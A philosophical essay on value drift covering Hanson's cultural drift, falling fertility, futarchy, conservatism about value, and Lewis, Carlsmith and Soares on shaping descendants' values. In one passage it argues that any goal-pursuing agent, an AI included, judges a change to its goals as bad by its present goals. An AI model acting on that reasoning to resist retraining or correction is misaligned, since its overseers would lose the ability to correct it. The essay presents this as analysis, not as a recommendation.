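Whether this process corrects loyalty, authority and purity or thins them out depends on the issue. If people opposed gay marriage because they thought it would harm children, evidence about the children could correct a mistake. The duty to cousins is less clear. Almost everyone can see that giving a job to a nephew is unfair to a better-qualified stranger, but only some people feel the force of the reply that a man should look after his own. The fairness argument may win because it is better. It may also win because it relies only on concerns that everyone shares, and leaves out something that half the population rightly cares about. The polls can't distinguish these cases.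 (Careful reflection might simplify values in a similar way, but that depends on how people do it.)

Because people who accept these arguments are responding to reasons, argument could simplify a society's values without any value drift.

### Status

People also adopt values to win respect. One LessWrong user suspects that most moral change comes from status games that amplify random aspects of what humans care about, except where people reason carefully about philosophy. For example, a society might happen to admire courage slightly more than piety. Ambitious young men compete to look brave, the bravest gain influence, and they admire bravery in the next generation. After a century, gentlemen are fighting duels over insults. If the society had happened to admire piety slightly more, it might have produced hermits instead.

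In a simple model, chance alone can make one moral quality far more common than another. Suppose a society begins with two admired people, one courageous and one pious. Each newcomer picks an admired person at random, imitates them and becomes admired for the same quality. In the long run, the share of courageous people is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that more than 90% of people end up with the same quality, even though neither quality had an advantage. If newcomers had an extra preference for whichever quality was already more popular, such extreme results would be even more common.

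Competition for status can exaggerate one value at the expense of the rest, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of things people care about. There is little evidence that it drives most moral change, and the user offers that claim only as an impression. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that concern for honour helped to sustain duelling and the binding of Chinese girls' feet, and later helped to end them. So competition for status can also spread criticism of a value. It can create variety too, because people who have no hope of winning one contest have a reason to start another. For example, a boy who is bad at fighting may become the best chess player in his village.

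### New values

New activities can add values without replacing any, as the early Internet did for the teenagers in Nickel's example. Nickel also cites efficiency and individualism, which emerged with the Industrial Revolution. New technology can also force people to make new moral choices. Mechanical ventilators, for example, made families and doctors decide when to stop keeping someone alive.

Ideas can also make values more complicated. Nickel describes research by the anthropologist Joel Robbins on the Urapmin, a society of about 400 people in Papua New Guinea. Adopting Christianity complicated their moral life, because its individualism conflicted with the importance they placed on relationships. People felt torn over how to share communal tasks, which suggests that they held both values at once.

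Nickel argues from examples, so he shows that values can multiply, but not that new ones appear faster than old ones vanish. Wealth and freedom should help values multiply, because people who don't have to spend all day finding food can devote themselves to mountaineering, stray dogs or early music. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries' values diverged, which is hard to reconcile with every society drifting towards the same few values. But countries could grow more different from each other even as each country's values became simpler.

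A society can also become richer in values while the people in it become narrower. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* makes a similar point about tools: a population has more kinds of tool when its members' toolkits overlap less. If 100 people own ten tools each, the group has ten kinds when everyone owns the same ones and 1,000 when no two people own the same tool. Likewise, a city might contain monks, gamblers and animal rescuers who each care intensely about a few things, while every villager in an earlier age had to balance family, land, church and neighbours.

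Specialisation affects how fragile value is. A gambler who cares nothing for animals does much less damage than Yudkowsky's all-powerful minds would, if animal rescuers can still stop him from running a dog fight. But specialisation can also leave each value dangerously dependent on a few people. If the last few members of a religious order die, a way of caring for people may be lost.

### Counting values

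Archaeologists can at least try to measure whether technology has become simpler. Wendell Oswalt, whose work Henrich uses, counted the kinds of tools each society used to get food and the working parts in those tools. Tasmanians came a distant last in a comparison with 12 other foraging groups. But even for technology, researchers disagree about what complexity means. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds that some models define it by how much a trait improves fitness, others by how inaccurately people copy the trait or how many elements it contains.

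There appears to be no direct measure of how complex a society's values have been over time. Most surveys use a fixed list of questions, so they can track support for obedience or divorce but can't detect a value their designers never thought of. They also go back only a few decades. For earlier centuries, historians would have to rely on sources like sermons, wills and letters, which mostly record the concerns of people who could write.

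Researchers could borrow a measure from ecology. If pᵢ is the share of a society's moral concern that goes to value i, the effective number of values is 1/Σpᵢ². A society that divides its concern equally among ten values scores 10. One that gives 91% to a single value and 1% to each of the other nine scores about 1.2, despite still having all ten. Researchers could use this measure to detect when values had nearly disappeared, before they were lost completely. But they would first have to decide what counts as one value, and the score would depend on their choice. For example, they could count "family" as a single value or as twenty separate duties to parents, children, widows and cousins.

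Without such a measure, nobody can say whether values as a whole are becoming simpler. The evidence is better for particular pressures on particular values, such as a ranking that makes law students forget why they wanted to study law. A society could also lose values that mattered to its members without its values becoming simpler. If ten new values replaced the duty to cousins, the effective number of values would rise, but the grandmother who took in her cousin would still think that something important had been lost.

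## Has cultural evolution stopped correcting harmful values?

Robin Hanson worries that selection among human societies has become too weak, whereas the rats gave up art because selection among them was fierce. He thinks harmful norms used to disappear without anyone intending it, because the societies that held them failed and their neighbours replaced them. Now that such failure is rare, he argues, norms drift in ways that damage the societies that hold them. *My Culture Posts*, his index of his writing on the subject, lists more than fifty posts from 2018 to February 2025, and he has written many more since.

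Hanson calls this process cultural drift. A norm is adaptive if it helps the people who hold it to survive, have descendants and pass on their way of life. Norms drift, in his sense, when they change without regard to whether they are adaptive. Cultural drift therefore differs from value drift. If a good argument persuaded a whole society to stop having children, Hanson would say that its culture had drifted, but its values would not have drifted, because people had responded to a reason.

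### Copying on trust

Hanson builds on a theory about why people accept the norms they grow up with. Boyd and Richerson argue in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* that most tools and institutions of any complexity are beyond what one person could invent. The ship's compass began with Chinese diviners, who set polished spoons of magnetic ore on smooth surfaces. Chinese sailors later floated magnetised needles on water. Europeans fixed the magnets to a card marked with 32 points, and somebody replaced the iron nails in the compass box with brass screws. An apprentice who uses brass because his master does will make a better compass, even if he doesn't know that iron pulls the needle off course.

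An apprentice benefits from copying customs without questioning them. Suppose she inherits 100 customs, of which 90 help her and 10 harm her, and she drops every one that looks pointless. If half of the harmful customs and a fifth of the helpful ones look pointless to her, she loses 5 harmful customs and 18 helpful ones. She would have done better to copy everything, unless the harmful customs did far more harm than the helpful ones did good.

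But copying everything also lets harmful beliefs spread. Boyd and Richerson think people can limit this spread but can't prevent it entirely without losing the benefits of accumulated culture. They mention the Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy and failed to attract enough followers. The sect's failure stopped the celibacy rule from spreading, though its members had not rejected the rule themselves.

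### Norms that only whole societies can test

A fisherman can try a new hook by himself and compare his catch with his neighbours', but he can't try a new kind of marriage if everyone he might marry expects the old kind. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson says that each feature of a culture has a smallest scale at which it can vary, from a family or firm up to almost the whole world. One of his examples is paid organ donation, which only Iran allows. Other countries will copy Iran only if it does conspicuously well.

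A norm that everyone in a society must share can improve only through selection between societies, when those with better versions grow or attract imitators while others shrink. Hanson thinks this kind of selection matters more than selection within a group. He points out that more of life on Earth came from fragmented habitats such as coral reefs and rainforests, which hold many small species, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few large ones. When his interviewer asked how big the difference was for species, he called it substantial but said he would have to check the papers.

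Technology and business are mostly exempt from Hanson's worry because their results appear quickly and close by. An engineer can test a hundred batteries and keep the best. Hanson's *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026) proposes that people should innovate only as fast as they get feedback. When norms about marriage, war or religion change, the effects on a society's health may take decades or centuries to appear. The distinction is useful, but some inventions have both quick and slow effects. Doctors soon knew that the contraceptive pill worked, but its effects on marriage and family size took decades to appear.

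### Four changes since 1700

Hanson thinks selection kept shared norms roughly adaptive until a few centuries ago, and that four conditions have since got worse.

| | Around 1700 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct cultures | Hundreds of thousands, mostly peasant communities of about 1,000 people | One or two hundred national cultures, and an elite culture that spans most of them |
| Fate of failing cultures | War, famine or disease ruined them, and neighbours absorbed them | They rarely die |
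| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | Less than 20 years |
| Attitude to changing norms | People mostly tried to avoid it | People celebrate it |

A simple model from biology shows how the first three conditions combine. Let V be the variance among cultures in some norm, and S the strength of selection among them. In each generation, selection closes a fraction V·S of the gap between the average norm and the one that circumstances favour. If the favoured norm moves by k per generation, the gap eventually settles at

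k / (V·S).

If circumstances changed 50 times as fast while V and S each fell to a tenth, the gap would become 5,000 times as wide. The gap would take many generations to reach that width, so the harm could stay hidden for a long time. With a single world culture, V would be zero and selection would close none of the gap. The fourth condition adds random changes, which largely cancel out in the average of 100,000 independently changing cultures but not in a single culture.

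The factor of 50 comes from Hanson's figures for economic growth, and it may exaggerate how much norms need to change. An economy can double by producing twice as many shoes, with little need for new rules about marriage. His claim about variety is also only partly right. White and Muthukrishna's finding that educated people in most countries hold more American values fits his picture of a global elite, but Jackson and Medvedev found countries moving apart on divorce, homosexuality and obedience in children. Hanson says that people who praise multiculturalism usually mean food, clothes and holidays, which matter little for survival, but this does not address differences over family life.

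### Activists and confident consciences

Hanson himself now doubts that the loss of variety and selection can explain how quickly modern culture has gone wrong. In September 2026 he wrote that activism seems to him the main reason. On his account, poets, philosophers and artists once had the highest intellectual status. When scientists and businessmen began to gain status by innovating, their rivals started innovating too, in morals and politics as well as art. High schools and colleges then brought young people together, and they formed their own cultures. Hanson says that in his surveys, the young win at least three quarters of their cultural conflicts with the old.

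A reader of Hanson's *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026) objected that Giotto transformed painting around 1300, centuries before artists had modern science to envy. Even if Hanson's history is right, it shows only that activists did not choose their causes for the sake of adaptation, and some of those causes might have been adaptive anyway.

In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, Hanson adds that modern people prefer abstract principles to specific rules, which are easier to copy. "Feed any cousin who comes to the door" is easy to pass on. If a grandmother teaches "be loyal to your family" instead, one grandchild may conclude that he owes his relatives money and another that he owes them a visit. Such errors might cancel out if everyone learned from different people, but whole societies learn from the same films and historical events. Hanson admits that drift might have been worse without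 abstraction, since specific rules go out of date faster. By September 2026 he had also considered whether modern norms decay quickly because they are more specific than people pretend. He decided that this explained little, because many of the norms that changed most, such as those on slavery and democracy, are easy to state abstractly.

Hanson gives more weight to moral self-confidence. *Morally Full Of Ourselves* suggests that people judge their status partly by their absolute wealth, so almost everyone in a rich society behaves as a small elite once did. Medieval farmers enforced morality among their neighbours and left wider questions to priests and lords, while their descendants campaign about how people live on other continents. Hanson says this confidence makes people reluctant to tolerate cultures with very different morals, which further reduces cultural variety. His theory fits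 several trends, including smaller families and wider moral concern, but he developed it after those trends were known. His remark that several AI language models described the theory as plausible adds little support.

### Falling fertility

Hanson came to the subject through birth rates, and he still calls falling fertility the clearest example of decay. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs roughly 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries were below that level. Hanson blames half a dozen cultural trends, such as longer education, more intensive parenting and the belief that people should marry only once they are established. He thinks so many harmful trends at once point to a fault in the process that produces norms.

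Hanson expects world population to start falling in about 30 years and innovation then to slow to a stop. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a largely sympathetic essay by his interviewer, cites a UN projection that population will peak around 2080, more than 20 years later than Hanson's date. He links population to innovation through economic models in which people produce ideas. If each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and ideas per person stay constant, all later generations together will produce only twice as many ideas as the present one.

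Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says his results are not a forecast. Boyd, whom the essay quotes, thinks universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on the number of people. He would worry more if the population were down to 100,000. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. Hanson accepts that sufficiently cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubts it will arrive in time.

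He forecasts that fast-growing religious groups will eventually replace the present world culture, as Christians replaced pagan Rome. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate they would number about 410 million in 200 years and 8 billion in nearly 290. This assumes that their children keep joining and that nothing interrupts the growth. One sceptic expects that a much larger Amish population would split and that some groups would rediscover liberal values.

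Low fertility is good evidence that selection has not kept one important set of norms adaptive, but it is weaker evidence of general decay. The world's population grew more than tenfold during the three centuries when Hanson thinks cultural evolution was breaking down, which is a remarkable success by his own measure. He attributes the modern gains mainly to societies copying more successful ones, and says that other harms may not appear for a long time. That could be true, but then the claim of general decay is, for now, supported mostly by theory. According to Brown and Richerson (2014), evolutionary researchers still disagree about whether people behave maladaptively in modern environments.

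### Present values or adaptiveness

Konkvistador feared that evolution would erode what people care about, while Hanson fears that too little selection leads people to care about things that cannot last. They can both be right, because Hanson thinks humanity is still in a period of plenty like the one in which Scott Alexander's imagined rats made art.

However, Konkvistador judges change by whether it preserves what we value now, while Hanson judges it by whether it is adaptive. A woman might have one child because she wants to choose her own work and home. If she values her autonomy for its own sake, her life is an improvement on that of her great-grandmother, who had no say in bearing eight. Judged by present values, the low birth rate isn't a fault in itself, though there could still be a loss, for instance if she had wanted three children and could not afford a larger flat.

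By the standard of adaptiveness, women's autonomy is a harmful value if it keeps fertility low. Suppose women in a free society average 1.4 children, while women in a strict society of the same size average 4. With a replacement rate of 2.1, the free society shrinks by a third in each generation and the strict one nearly doubles. After five generations, the free society has about 0.5% of their combined population. But if almost half of the strict society's children left for the free one, the strict society would stop growing. Autonomy can therefore survive low fertility as long as it attracts people raised in stricter societies, which is why Hanson watches groups that keep their children apart from outsiders.

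In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critic on LessWrong asks why any of this is a problem. The critic points out that if the Amish replace a culture that has stopped reproducing, selection is working as it should, and that the losses Hanson mentions, such as liberality and innovation, are losses only to people who already value them. Hanson replied that this was his point. He said Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent its fall, and that he takes an outside view so that people will notice the threat.

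This makes adaptiveness a means of preserving other values. In *join we meta adaptionists*, Hanson says he prioritises it to save as much of his culture as possible, above all open intellectual inquiry. The woman with one child could agree with him, because if she wants there to be autonomous women in 300 years, she has a reason to care whether societies that respect autonomy survive.

Elsewhere Hanson treats adaptiveness as more than a means. *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* uses it as the standard for judging moral truth, and *Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality* (October 2026) dismisses the idea that humanity is converging on universal moral rules. He argues that morals vary because evolution requires them to, and that "The universe only speaks on morals via evolution." One reader replied that it matters whether moral realism is true. Even if moral realism is false, Hanson's conclusion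 doesn't follow. Slave-owning societies flourished for thousands of years, but that doesn't oblige anyone to approve of slavery. Hanson's case is much stronger as advice to people who want their values to last.

### Correction without collapse

Societies can also drop a harmful norm before it destroys them. A reader of *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* lists several examples. European parents stopped sending babies to wet nurses after doing so for a few hundred years. Industrial countries banned child labour in factories once people had seen its effects and families could live without the wages. Courts that had routinely given divorced mothers full custody moved towards shared custody when they saw that children suffered from losing their fathers. Boyd and Richerson's account of American churches also includes selection by choice, since congregations grow or shrink as people decide which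 preacher to hear.

Hanson agrees that cultures can improve by imitating successful societies, without unsuccessful ones having to die out. But he thinks societies have little left to gain from this because so many of them have already become alike. He also doubts that competition among activists can replace it, since a campaign can win by looking brave or original even when its effects on society are unknown.

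Hanson could point out that in the reader's examples, factory owners, parents and judges could see particular children suffering. Cofnas's account also predicts reform where victims attract sympathy. But nobody sees the children who are never born, and a shrinking population may be comfortable for decades, so ordinary criticism is much less likely to correct the norms behind low fertility.

Another objection is that people can reason their way to better norms. Hanson answers that conscience comes mostly from genes and upbringing, so a strong feeling that something is wrong shows only that the view has survived for a while. He allows that people can see when a norm causes suffering, and that intellectuals may make moral views more consistent. He thinks this influence of intellectuals is usually weak, but he doesn't measure it. His own proposals also depend on persuading people by argument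 to change what they value.

Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, argues that there is too much selection, while Hanson thinks there is too little. Tan argues that competition makes people and institutions pursue proxies, meaning simple indicators of their real goals. Law schools chasing a ranking would be an example. In Tan's account, modern technology intensifies this pursuit until it removes the variety needed for long-term adaptation. The two accounts are compatible if selection has become weaker among whole societies and stronger among songs, articles and careers within them.

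### Hanson's remedies

Hanson doesn't want to bring back famine and war, and he thinks breaking the world into many isolated societies is infeasible. According to the interviewer's essay, milder ways of increasing variety fail too, because children leave small communities for the wider culture unless the community is very insular, and most people detest insular communities. Hanson would like people to stop honouring cultural activists and to tolerate deeper differences, but he thinks almost no one wants such tolerance.

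*Cultural Scope*, a post from late 2026, suggests letting culture determine less of life. For example, medicine and law could rely less on prestige. Fewer shared norms would leave less room for drift. In the random-walk model, cutting 100 shared norms to 25 would halve the typical distance they drift. Hanson says nobody understands well what controls how much of life culture determines.

His other proposals would steer culture on purpose. *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* says that earlier writers, starting with the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1971, wanted something similar but did not explain how to stop leaders from serving themselves. Hanson would address this with markets, either by letting capitalism run almost all of life, including fertility and government, or by having traders bet on the future adaptive success of small groups. *the end of culture* adds that a group's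 leaders should gain when the traders' estimate of its success rises and lose their jobs when it falls.

His favourite proposal is futarchy, a form of government that *Futarchy* sums up with the slogan "vote values, but bet beliefs". Citizens vote on how to measure success. Traders then bet on what the measure will be if the government adopts a policy, and separately on what it will be if the government does not. If the price is higher in the first set of bets, the government adopts the policy. The market cancels the bets whose condition wasn't met.

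*Culture-Guiding Futarchy* would put perhaps 30% of the weight on a long-term goal that people might come to treat as sacred and that a collapse of civilisation would delay, such as having a million people live in space. The rest would go to ordinary goals such as peace, income and leisure. Suppose traders expect a policy to lower the ordinary score from 60 to 58 but raise the long-term score from 40 to 50. The weighted total rises from 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 to 0.7 × 58 + 0.3 × 50 = 55.6, so the policy passes. Hanson thinks citizens would make sacrifices for a sacred goal that they wouldn't make for an ordinary one.

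A million people could live in space without free inquiry or autonomy, so the goal protects these values, which Hanson loves, only if citizens include them in the measure. Distant goals also provide little feedback. A trader who is right about the year 2200 will be dead before the result is known, and can profit earlier only if other traders come to agree with her. Hanson argues that investors would care more about the distant future if the law allowed foundations to reinvest their money indefinitely. That would give some investors a reason to bet, but it wouldn't reveal any sooner whether the bets were right.

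Hanson himself says even the best experts have little idea how a government could change culture to prevent collapse, and he thinks getting people to value adaptation would be hardest of all. He therefore wants to practise on companies, where traders could link measures of a firm's culture to its share price and learn the results within years. Chief executives already have the power and the motive to improve their firms' cultures, but by his figures about two thirds of their attempts fail.

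## Should we want our values to outlast us?

In 2010, Robin Hanson wrote that it was "ok (if not ideal)" for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. But he now looks for ways to make free inquiry outlive him. Whether his earlier view was right depends on whether abandoning our values would in itself make the future worse.

### Letting values drift

Gordon Seidoh Worley's LessWrong post *Let Values Drift* (2019) argues that worry about drift starts from a mistake about what values are. Worley thinks there is only the act of valuing, though we speak of values as if they were objects a person could keep or lose. In this account, the brain registers things as good, bad or neutral, much as a thermostat's sensor registers heat, and whatever it registers as good becomes more habitual. A woman who "has" altruism is one whose brain keeps registering helpful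 acts as good. Her altruism is a pattern that observers notice afterwards, and Worley compares its drift to the drift of continents on a map.

He suspects that people fear drift because they are attached to their current values and afraid of impermanence. Some effective altruists may lose their commitment, and he advises letting them drift. Circumstances made them altruists, and he thinks we should accept it if changed circumstances end their commitment. He adds that we would be troubled to find fascists arranging incentives to keep their members loyal whatever the evidence, and that we should be equally troubled when altruists do it.

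The theory of habits doesn't support this advice. A coastline is also only a pattern, but people who live on it still mind when the sea destroys their village. If the altruist stops giving, fewer people get help, whether the value she lost was an object or a habit.

Another LessWrong user objected that circumstances produced every value anyone holds, so if Worley's argument from circumstances is a reason to let altruism go, it is also a reason to let every other value go. Worley's conclusion depends on the further premise that a value is not worth keeping if it could have turned out differently. The user replied that this premise is itself a judgement about what matters, and saw no reason to accept it.

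Worley replied that he was not telling anyone what to do and only found resistance to drift strange. But he also wrote that it seems odd to hold on to anything except what is useful and adaptive in one's circumstances. That is a standard, much like Hanson's, and an altruist doesn't have to share it. The comparison with fascists also relies on a value, respect for people's autonomy, which Worley would presumably like to last.

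Some of the disagreement is about what "drift" means. Worley's first intuition was that drift is good, because people update their values as they gain evidence and time to think. But as one critic pointed out, people who worry about drift have in mind something narrower, more like a cosmic ray that alters the brain than a good moral argument.

### Value deathism

Nine years earlier, Vladimir Nesov's *Value Deathism* (2010) had criticized this kind of acceptance. It responds to Hanson's remark and a similar one by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who had written that human values have always changed and will go on changing. Nesov compares both men to people who make peace with death. Because death seems unavoidable, some people persuade themselves that it is not real, by believing in an afterlife, and others that it is desirable. But whether we can avoid death and whether death is bad are separate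 questions. Likewise, values may be bound to change as new generations replace old ones, but this doesn't make the change good. Nesov adds that gradual change only feels more acceptable than sudden change, since the loss is the same if both lead to the same values.

He is right about the logic, though gradual change at least gives people time to notice and object. Other users were not persuaded. One said he would love to be undisputed ruler of the universe and asked whether it was defeatist not to try. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to stop drift at any cost, but it does not answer Nesov's claim that we lose something, because people can regret what they cannot sensibly pursue. Hanson concedes as much with the words "if not ideal".

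Another user observed that evolution has already changed every adult's values, at puberty, and asked whether anyone was worse off for coming to care about sex. Few adults would want to go back. But Konkvistador would say that they were bound to feel this way after the change, and an eight-year-old who learned what was coming might well be horrified.

The answer also depends on whose values we mean by "ours". One user distinguished the values of modern, educated Westerners from those that all civilisations have shared, such as the view that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life. Goertzel and Hanson seem relaxed about losing modern Western values. Nesov's warning is much more alarming if it also covers shared values such as gratitude.

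Nesov claims that a future with different values won't be "anywhere as good as it could've been otherwise". Even if this is true, such a future could be better than the present. Suppose our descendants cure cancer but stop caring about their cousins. We might prefer their world to ours, while wishing they had done the first without the second. So a future that abandons one of our values is worse than the present by our standards only if everything else stays the same, which it won't over several centuries.

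### Caring and continuing to care

Nobody would accept $1,000 a year for life on condition that someone tortures their family a minute after they die. A reader of Nesov's post used this example to show that people care about events they will never see. If they do, they also have a reason to care about the values of whoever makes decisions after they die.

Suppose the grandmother who took in her cousin wants relatives in trouble to have somewhere to go. She expects her descendants to house eight of them over the next century if they inherit the duty, and two if they don't. In Yudkowsky's model, her utility function is the number of relatives housed, so she prefers by 8 to 2 that her descendants inherit the duty. Descendants without it won't feel that anything is missing, but she is choosing now, by her own utility function, which doesn't include how satisfied they feel. The same reasoning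 applies to anything that pursues goals, including an AI. An agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it, so the change is bad by its present goals.

The argument is weaker for most individuals than for a ruler or a powerful AI. One LessWrong user noted that if an ordinary person with common values loses them, the world hardly changes, because many other people still hold them. The argument is stronger for a whole society, because everyone in it may lose the same value at once.

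It also assumes that people are right about what they value, and most people suspect that some of their moral views are mistaken without knowing which. One of Nesov's readers thought that his ancestors had condemned lending at interest only because they had never seen how well loans work in a modern economy. Suppose a woman is 80% sure that one of her moral views is sound, by standards she would accept on reflection. Some process of change will correct the view with probability c if it is mistaken, and spoil it with probability d if it is sound. The chance that the view is sound afterwards is

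0.8 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × c.

This is higher than 80% only if c is more than four times d. A debate that corrects half of all mistaken views and spoils a tenth of sound ones raises her chance of being right to 82%, while a process that reverses 30% of views regardless of their merits lowers it to 62%. If she starts out 95% sure, c has to be more than 19 times d. The numbers are invented, and the model treats both kinds of error as equally bad. But it illustrates why knowing that we are fallible gives us a reason to welcome only processes that are much better at correcting mistakes than at making them.

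In another LessWrong exchange, Nesov similarly argues that not every change is an improvement. He doesn't want to freeze morality, because morality already includes views about which changes to welcome, and these leave room for new ideas. He uses "drift" to mean that people forget which changes they consider improvements. A user replied that people can approve of every step at the time and still end up with very different values, as a ten-year-old does on the way to adulthood. Another user said that his present values include wanting future decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like. Someone who wants that would go against his own values by locking in today's opinions.

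### Keeping what already exists

All these arguments for preservation assume that our values are better, at least by our own standards, than whatever would replace them. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people can have a reason to keep something valuable even when the replacement would be better. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value". *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person treats the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when it deserved respect as the particular thing it was. He added that some things matter because of their relation to a particular person, and that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their wishes.

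Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains Cohen's essay, puts the bias into symbols. Let x and y be the values of the old thing and the new one, and let Δ(x) be the extra weight that the old thing gets because it exists. Replacing it is right only if

y − x > Δ(x).

If the old statue is worth 10 and the extra weight is 3, a statue worth 12 should not replace it, but one worth 14 should. Cohen did not say how large the weight is. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how far this truth should prevail over others in practice.

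Cohen's examples include statues and All Souls, his Oxford college, but a moral custom also exists and may be valuable. If the villagers' duty to cousins was valuable, they had some reason to keep it even if the city's morality was slightly better. But not every good thing is worth preserving for ever. Nebel points out that nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, and the same may be true of some customs.

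Cohen's principle offers little to people who want their values to last, because it protects whatever exists at the time. Nebel imagines that All Souls starts hosting children's birthday parties, becomes a Christian rock label, and could then change back. If the new All Souls has any value of its own, the principle gives its fellows a reason to keep it as it is. Bader describes a similar problem. Suppose a society has a morality worth 10 and should replace it with one worth 14. If it mistakenly adopts one worth 12 instead, that morality gets an extra weight of 3 because it now exists, and the society should no longer switch to the better one. So the grandmother has a reason to resist the morality of the city, but once her grandchildren live by that morality, they have a similar reason to resist hers.

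The principle even supports something like value deathism. As Bader reads Cohen, it also covers future things that will exist whatever we choose. If one morality is certain to replace another, both get the extra weight, so the principle gives nobody a reason to regret the change, though Nesov would still regret it.

Some philosophers doubt that we need a special principle to explain Cohen's examples. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that people who judge actions by their results can explain many of these examples by counting historical significance as valuable. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that Cohen's cases do not favour his view over standard ones, though a new case might.

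Others think we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them. Samuel Scheffler, whose view Nebel also examines, thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) starts from the observation that severing an attachment is painful. These accounts suit moral change better, but the reasons they provide last only as long as the attachment. The grandmother's family has reason not to mock her sense of duty while she is alive. But if her great-grandchildren never form the attachment, nobody will be left to feel the pain of losing it.

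### Ruling over descendants

Preserving a value, unlike preserving a statue, can wrong people, because it means shaping those who will hold it. C. S. Lewis attacked an extreme form of this in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines in an essay on whether people who build AI are seeking too much control over the future. Lewis thought that every advance in controlling nature gives some people power over others, and earlier generations power over later ones. He imagined a generation, perhaps in the hundredth century, that could make its descendants value whatever it liked. A few hundred members of that generation, whom he called the conditioners, would then rule over everyone who came after them.

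Parents and teachers have always influenced the young, but Lewis thought the conditioners would differ from them in more than power. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches this to his son, passes on a standard that binds them both. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe this, but finds patriotic sons useful, is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for his own purposes. Lewis believed in an objective morality, which he called the Tao, that all cultures have broadly recognised. He thought that rule over others could only be tyranny without belief in such a standard.

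Carlsmith takes this worry seriously because moral realism might be true. People who think morality is only a matter of preference might then stop looking for the truth and lock in the wrong future. But Lewis has no advice for a world without moral truths, and his argument would condemn ordinary parents there along with the conditioners. A parent who teaches a small child to share can't ask whether the child's real values favour sharing, because the child doesn't have settled values yet.

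Carlsmith also argues that people can be free even if someone else chose their values. He imagines a choice between creating Alice, who wants only paperclips, and Bob, who loves joy. Someone who creates Bob and gives him a powerful machine can predict that he will use it to make joy. But nobody has tampered with Bob's mind, and he can deliberate for as long as he likes. Brainwashing Alice until she resembled Bob would be different, because it would override wishes she already has.

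This is convincing in Bob's case, but real children exist before their values have formed, so preserving a value for centuries would mean influencing actual children as well as deciding which people will exist. Carlsmith acknowledges that the distinction doesn't solve everything. A dictator who filled the future with happy copies of himself would still look like a tyrant, even if he hadn't brainwashed anyone.

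Carlsmith judges influence on people who already exist by familiar standards. It matters whether they consent, whether they understand what is happening and can leave, and whether the influence works through arguments or by rewiring their brains. He thinks such standards could apply even if there were moral truths, since knowing the truth would not entitle anyone to force it into other people's heads. He makes an exception for something like self-defence. He thinks it would be right to shoot a Nazi with a dart that permanently made him kind if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. The justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, so it would not extend to a harmless neighbour who collects paperclips.

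Leaving values alone does not avoid Lewis's objection. If we decline to influence our descendants, other people will, and they have no better right to do so than we do. If nobody does it deliberately, chance and natural selection will shape our descendants' values. Carlsmith grants that chance and natural selection cannot dominate anyone as a tyrant can, but he sees no reason in principle to prefer them to human influence. Concern for our successors' freedom is therefore a reason to leave them able to change the values they inherit, whether or not we guide them. A reader of his essay suggested that a person is freer if he can learn why he has his values and reject them. The reader would also let each generation undo the previous one's choices, as long as it leaves the next one equally free.

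### Fingerprints on the future

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), the AI researcher Nate Soares proposes a middle position. He thinks that a small group of people may have to take drastic action to stop others from destroying the world with AI. He considers the objection that this would give the group too much control over the future, and answers that they should make the world safe, then pass the larger questions to some healthy process that allows for moral growth. He wants a future that is "great on its own terms", without anyone locking in today's moral opinions, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in theirs.

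A critic replied that the future cannot have terms of its own. In the critic's view, the present is better than ancient Rome by our standards, but the present cannot itself care. The critic also said that no process for developing values is neutral, because people must use their existing values to choose one. For example, somebody must decide who takes part and what counts as persuasion rather than manipulation. The critic was content with this and objected only to pretending otherwise. One of Soares's defenders answered that nobody had proposed a future with no basis in human values. The point, the defender said, was to stop the people in control of the AI from favouring their own current values over everyone else's, or over those that humanity would develop if its moral understanding improved.

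The defence succeeds, but only by giving up the claim to neutrality. Soares writes that he himself cares about fairness, moral progress and humanity's ability to choose its own future. A Roman who believed that the young should follow their ancestors' customs would have designed a process to make sure they did, and would have called that process healthy. Still, Soares's proposal requires much less agreement from future people than a fixed moral code would. They could share our belief in fair procedures and open argument but disagree with us about divorce, eating meat and marriage between cousins.

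### Descendants who know what we know

Suppose that by 2400 people no longer love their own children more than anyone else's. They bring up all children together, and the children thrive. These people have made no factual mistakes. They know how parents feel now, have thought about it carefully, and see that love as a touching form of favouritism. Many people today would find this sad, and some would find it monstrous.

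Worley would let well-informed descendants keep their values, since they value what their circumstances have led them to value. But he would then have to say the same about equally well-informed descendants who had come to enjoy cruelty, unless he appealed to some value of his own.

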